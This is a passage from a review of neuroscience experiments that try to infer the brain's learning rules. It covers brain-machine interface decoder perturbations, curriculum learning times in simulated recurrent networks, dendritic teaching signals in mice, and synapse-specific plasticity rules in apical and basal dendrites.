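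Visual feedback causes a second problem, because what an animal sees as it watches the cursor also drives its motor cortex. Portes and colleagues gave some networks a feedback signal that entered through weights proportional to $M$. They still identified the supervised networks correctly over a wide range of feedback strengths. With strong feedback, however, they misidentified the networks trained by reinforcement, probably because the feedback pushed activity along the directions of $M$.

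Noise shared between neurons is perhaps the most worrying problem, since real recordings contain a lot of it. Suppose the noise in the two-neuron example always moves both neurons together by the same amount. Their effects on the cursor then can't be separated, so reinforcement learning changes both neurons equally. Its predicted direction becomes (0.71, 0.71), which is nearly the same as the supervised prediction of (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.99 between them. The simulations show the same effect. When the noise occupied only a few dimensions, the researchers couldn't reliably identify the networks trained by supervised learning. They could still identify the ones trained by reinforcement learning, and both kinds became easier to identify as the noise spread over more dimensions.

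An experimenter also has to estimate $M$. Portes and colleagues did this by training the network on the first decoder until it had mastered it, then using regression to relate the main patterns in the network's activity to the cursor's movements. The estimate was closer to the true internal model than to the first decoder, and it was good enough to identify supervised learning as long as the old and new decoders were not too similar. However, all the networks had learned the first decoder by supervised learning, including those that later switched to reinforcement learning. An animal that had used reinforcement learning from the beginning would have no internal model, but the regression would still produce an estimate of one.

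The derivation also assumes that only the connections among the recorded neurons change. According to *Functional reorganization of motor cortex connectivity during learning* (2026), it is unclear where in the brain the changes happen. The correlations between motor cortex neurons stay largely the same when an animal learns something in less than an hour, so some researchers think fast learning happens mainly in areas that send signals to the motor cortex. If they are right, a matrix fitted to the motor cortex's activity could still change, but the change would reflect new inputs rather than new connections.

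### The idea applied to monkeys

*Identifying cortical learning algorithms using brain-machine interfaces*, a conference poster by Pereira da Silva, Alevi and colleagues (2025), compared several learning algorithms with public recordings from monkeys. The recorded activity has about 100 dimensions and the cursor has two, so activity can change in about 98 dimensions without moving the cursor. Learning algorithms that perform equally well can differ in these "output-null" dimensions, which are like the second neuron in the example above.

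They trained feedforward and recurrent networks with gradient descent, a form of FA based on an internal model, or reinforcement learning. They combined these rules with three strategies, called direct, re-aiming and remodelling. In re-aiming, the animal keeps its existing repertoire of movements and aims elsewhere. If the new decoder turns the cursor 30 degrees to the left, the animal can aim 30 degrees to the right. Re-aiming confines activity to few dimensions, so the three rules produced more similar changes under re-aiming than under the other strategies. It would therefore be hard to identify the learning rule of an animal that re-aims.

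All the algorithms learned the task. Pereira da Silva and colleagues used linear regression to compare the resulting changes with those in the monkeys. A combination of algorithms, some using an internal model and some not, best explained the monkeys' changes, though part of the change fitted none of the algorithms.

A combination of the two rules is plausible, but regression can produce a mixture even when only one is at work. Suppose two neurons changed in the direction (0.8, 0.6). This equals 0.35 times the reinforcement prediction of (1, 0) plus 0.75 times the supervised prediction of (0.6, 0.8), so it looks like a mixture. But supervised learning alone would predict the same change if the internal model were (0.8, 0.6) and the experimenter's estimate of it were slightly wrong. Changing the decoder a second time could help separate these explanations, because an internal model estimated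 from the first change would have to predict the second one too.

### Curricula

Another experiment uses learning times instead of neural recordings. Laboratory animals usually learn a hard task through a series of easier ones, or curriculum, chosen by the experimenter. In *Curriculum Learning as a Tool to Uncover Learning Principles in the Brain*, Kepple, Engelken and Rajan (2022) asked whether how long an animal takes to learn under different curricula could reveal how it learns.

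Kepple and colleagues simulated this with recurrent networks of 350 units. In one task, the network receives a stream of cues on its left and right for 2.4 seconds and then reports which side had more. In the other, the cues last half a second and a half-second delay comes before the answer. Some networks learned only from errors in the answer. For others, the loss also penalised activity that did not keep a running count of the difference between left and right. Both groups were trained with backpropagation through time and Adam, so in this report's terms they had the same learning rule and different losses. Kepple and colleagues use "learning rule" for the loss itself.

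A curriculum could start with a short cue period, a short delay or a large difference between the two sides, and become harder each time the network got 75% of test trials right. The table shows the median number of weight updates a network needed to finish, with a limit of 500.

| Task | Curriculum | Loss on the answer only | Loss on the answer and the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long stream of cues | none | 325 | 200 |
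| Long stream of cues | lengthening cue period | 190 | no significant gain |
| Long stream of cues | shrinking difference | 134 | no significant gain |
| Cues, then delay | none | not learned | not learned |
| Cues, then delay | lengthening delay | 154 | 150 |
| Cues, then delay | shrinking difference | not learned | 226 |

Standard analyses of activity could not distinguish the groups of fully trained networks. In every group, the activity had an effective dimensionality of about 1.5, and its main direction followed the difference between left and right. But the completion times distinguished the groups, and with 20 networks per curriculum, a simple classifier identified the loss in over 90% of samples. The classifier used comparisons with networks trained without a curriculum, which should make it less sensitive to how fast an animal learns in general.

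The samples all came from the same sets of 50 networks with one architecture, so this is not a held-out test. The number of animals needed is also a practical obstacle. The classifier compared three curricula with training without a curriculum, on two tasks, which makes five groups and about 100 animals if each animal learns only once. Kepple and colleagues point out that laboratories already train animals with curricula but publish almost nothing about how long each curriculum takes, so better record-keeping could provide some of the data.

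Nobody seems to have used curricula to separate learning rules in the narrower sense, but the delay task might make this possible. Once a delay is much longer than e-prop's eligibility traces last, e-prop can no longer use them to link an error to the activity that caused it. Backpropagation through time has no such fixed limit. If the delay is increased gradually, an e-prop network would probably stop learning to handle longer delays at a point that depends on how fast its traces fade.

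### Teaching signals in dendrites

All of these experiments infer a learning rule from its effects. A more direct approach is to look for the signal that determines how a neuron changes. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025) took this approach in mice. According to MIT, where the team did the work, *Nature* published the study in February 2026.

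They chose eight or ten neurons in each mouse and assigned them at random to two equal groups, P+ and P−. Activity in the P+ neurons rotated a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the P− neurons rotated it away. A mouse that reached the target within 28 seconds received a drop of sugar water. The researchers set the target so that the mouse's activity before training would have reached it about half the time. As in the experiment by Portes and colleagues, the researchers knew how each neuron affected the result, so they knew which neurons should become more active and which less active.

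All six mice learned the task. Over two weeks, the P+ neurons kept about the same activity while the P− neurons became less active. Following the gradient alone would have raised P+ activity as much as it lowered P− activity. Other neurons with similar initial activity ended up between the two groups, which suggests that a general decline in activity accompanied the task-specific changes. Portes and colleagues' scores would include any such decline.

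The neurons are pyramidal cells in layer 5 of the cortex. Each has a long dendrite, an input-receiving branch that reaches towards the surface of the brain. Several theories propose that feedback about errors arrives at the far end of this dendrite, separately from ordinary input near the cell body. The researchers recorded calcium signals, which rise when a neuron is active, from the cell body and the far end of the dendrite at nearly the same time. A large signal in one usually came with a large signal in the other, so they fitted a line that predicts the dendrite's signal from the cell body's. The residual, which is the dendrite's actual signal minus the predicted one, measures how strongly the dendrite responded for a given response in the cell body. If the line predicts 4 and the dendrite's signal is 5, the residual is +1.

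The residuals of P+ and P− neurons moved in opposite directions. In all six mice, P+ dendrites responded more strongly while the error was shrinking and P− dendrites while it was growing. If every neuron received the same teaching signal, the residuals should have risen and fallen together. The result counts against a rule in which one broadcast reward is the only signal these dendrites receive.

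The pattern could also arise without a teaching signal, because P+ activity reduces the error and P− activity increases it. Any input that made a neuron fire would therefore be followed by the same changes in error. Francioni and colleagues partly guarded against this by using residuals that are, by construction, unrelated to the size of the cell body's response. The pattern also remained when they used only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active while the error was growing and while it was shrinking. These controls don't show whether the signals change synapses or are part of ongoing computation. Caution is warranted because Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, link differences between dendrites and cell bodies in mouse frontal cortex to corrective movements as well as to learning.

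The strongest evidence that the signals matter for learning comes from an experiment that used light to activate inhibitory neurons near the brain's surface, which suppress the upper dendrites. The opposite error signals disappeared and the mice didn't learn properly. The light also made the layer 5 neurons less active overall, but this didn't make the task harder because the researchers had set the target from recordings made with the light on. Suppressing a whole dendrite probably disrupts more than its teaching signals, so the experiment shows that learning needs these dendrites but doesn't show exactly what they contribute.

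The signals don't match standard backpropagation either. Backpropagation would send a P+ neuron the same signal whenever the pattern was 30 degrees from its target, whether the pattern was turning towards the target or away from it. The residuals instead followed the change in the error and had opposite signs in the two cases. Francioni and colleagues suggest that this could fit a version of target propagation, a family of rules that give each neuron a target level of activity instead of a gradient.

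They also found that neurons with no effect on the screen, but whose activity was correlated with P+ or P− neurons, received the same signals as the group they resembled. An imperfect internal model would produce this result, because it would wrongly assign credit to those neurons. But reinforcement learning with shared noise would also change them in the same direction as their group, as the matrix $C$ shows. So the interface test can't distinguish these two explanations by whether credit spreads to correlated neurons.

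### Two rules in one neuron

In *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) repeatedly imaged individual synapses in the motor cortex of mice learning a movement, and looked for predictors of which synapses would become stronger. The neurons were layer 2/3 pyramidal cells, which have apical dendrites pointing towards the brain's surface and basal dendrites around the cell body.

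The answer depended on the dendrite. Basal synapses strengthened when their activity coincided with the neuron's own spikes, much as Hebb proposed. Apical synapses strengthened when they were active together with nearby synapses. If $x_i$ is the activity of synapse $i$ and $y$ is the neuron's output, the simplest formulas with these properties are

$$\Delta w_i^{\text{basal}} \propto x_i\, y, \qquad \Delta w_i^{\text{apical}} \propto x_i \sum_{j \text{ near } i} x_j$$

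The second formula doesn't contain $y$, so preventing the neuron from spiking shouldn't affect apical learning. When the researchers blocked spiking, basal strengthening diminished and apical strengthening didn't change. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the two rules predicted different effects of the same intervention.

UC San Diego's *Groundbreaking Study Uncovers How Our Brain Learns* says this surprised the researchers, since most accounts treat plasticity as uniform. Still, a single rule might explain both formulas if every synapse strengthens when it is active while the voltage around it is high. Near the cell body, that voltage would depend mostly on the neuron's spikes. Far out on an apical dendrite, it would depend mostly on neighbouring synapses, so one rule would appear as two different rules. To test this, an experimenter could strongly activate a cluster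 of neighbouring basal synapses while blocking the neuron's spikes. The single rule predicts that these synapses would strengthen anyway, whereas the basal formula above predicts no change.

Measurements that pool a neuron's synapses can be misleading, whether or not we count basal and apical plasticity as separate rules. Suppose 60 of a neuron's 100 synapses are basal and strengthen by 0.2, while 40 are apical and strengthen by 0.1. The average change is 0.16. If we assume for simplicity that blocking the spikes completely prevents basal strengthening and leaves apical strengthening unchanged, the average falls to 0.04. Someone who had only the averages would infer a rule in which spikes account for three quarters of all strengthening, but no synapse in the neuron follows that rule. The medians and norms that Nayebi and colleagues gave their classifiers pool the weights of a whole layer,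 so they would have the same problem.

The local rules that Gerstner sets out and the product of two functions that Lim and colleagues assumed both depend only on the activity of the two neurons that a synapse connects. The apical formula also depends on other neurons, so fitting either family of rules to recordings would return a rule that the apical synapses don't follow.

A classifier that must choose one label can't output a mixture of learning rules. If 60% of a random forest's trees predicted information alignment (IA) and 40% predicted Adam, the split would measure the forest's uncertainty, not the share of synapses using each rule. The interface test works somewhat better for mixtures because it compares the direction of the total change in activity, whichever synapses caused it. But two rules working together would produce a direction between their predictions, and a single rule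 with a slightly different internal model could produce that same direction.

A combination of rules at different kinds of synapse could be treated as a single learning rule. IA, which has separate updates for forward and backward weights, is already such a combination. But this makes the list of candidates longer. Four rules and two kinds of dendrite allow 16 combinations, and a third kind of connection raises the number to 64. A classifier would need example networks trained with each combination. Sorting the synapses first and identifying a rule for each kind separately keeps the list at four, but it requires knowing which dendrite each synapse is on, as Wright and colleagues did.
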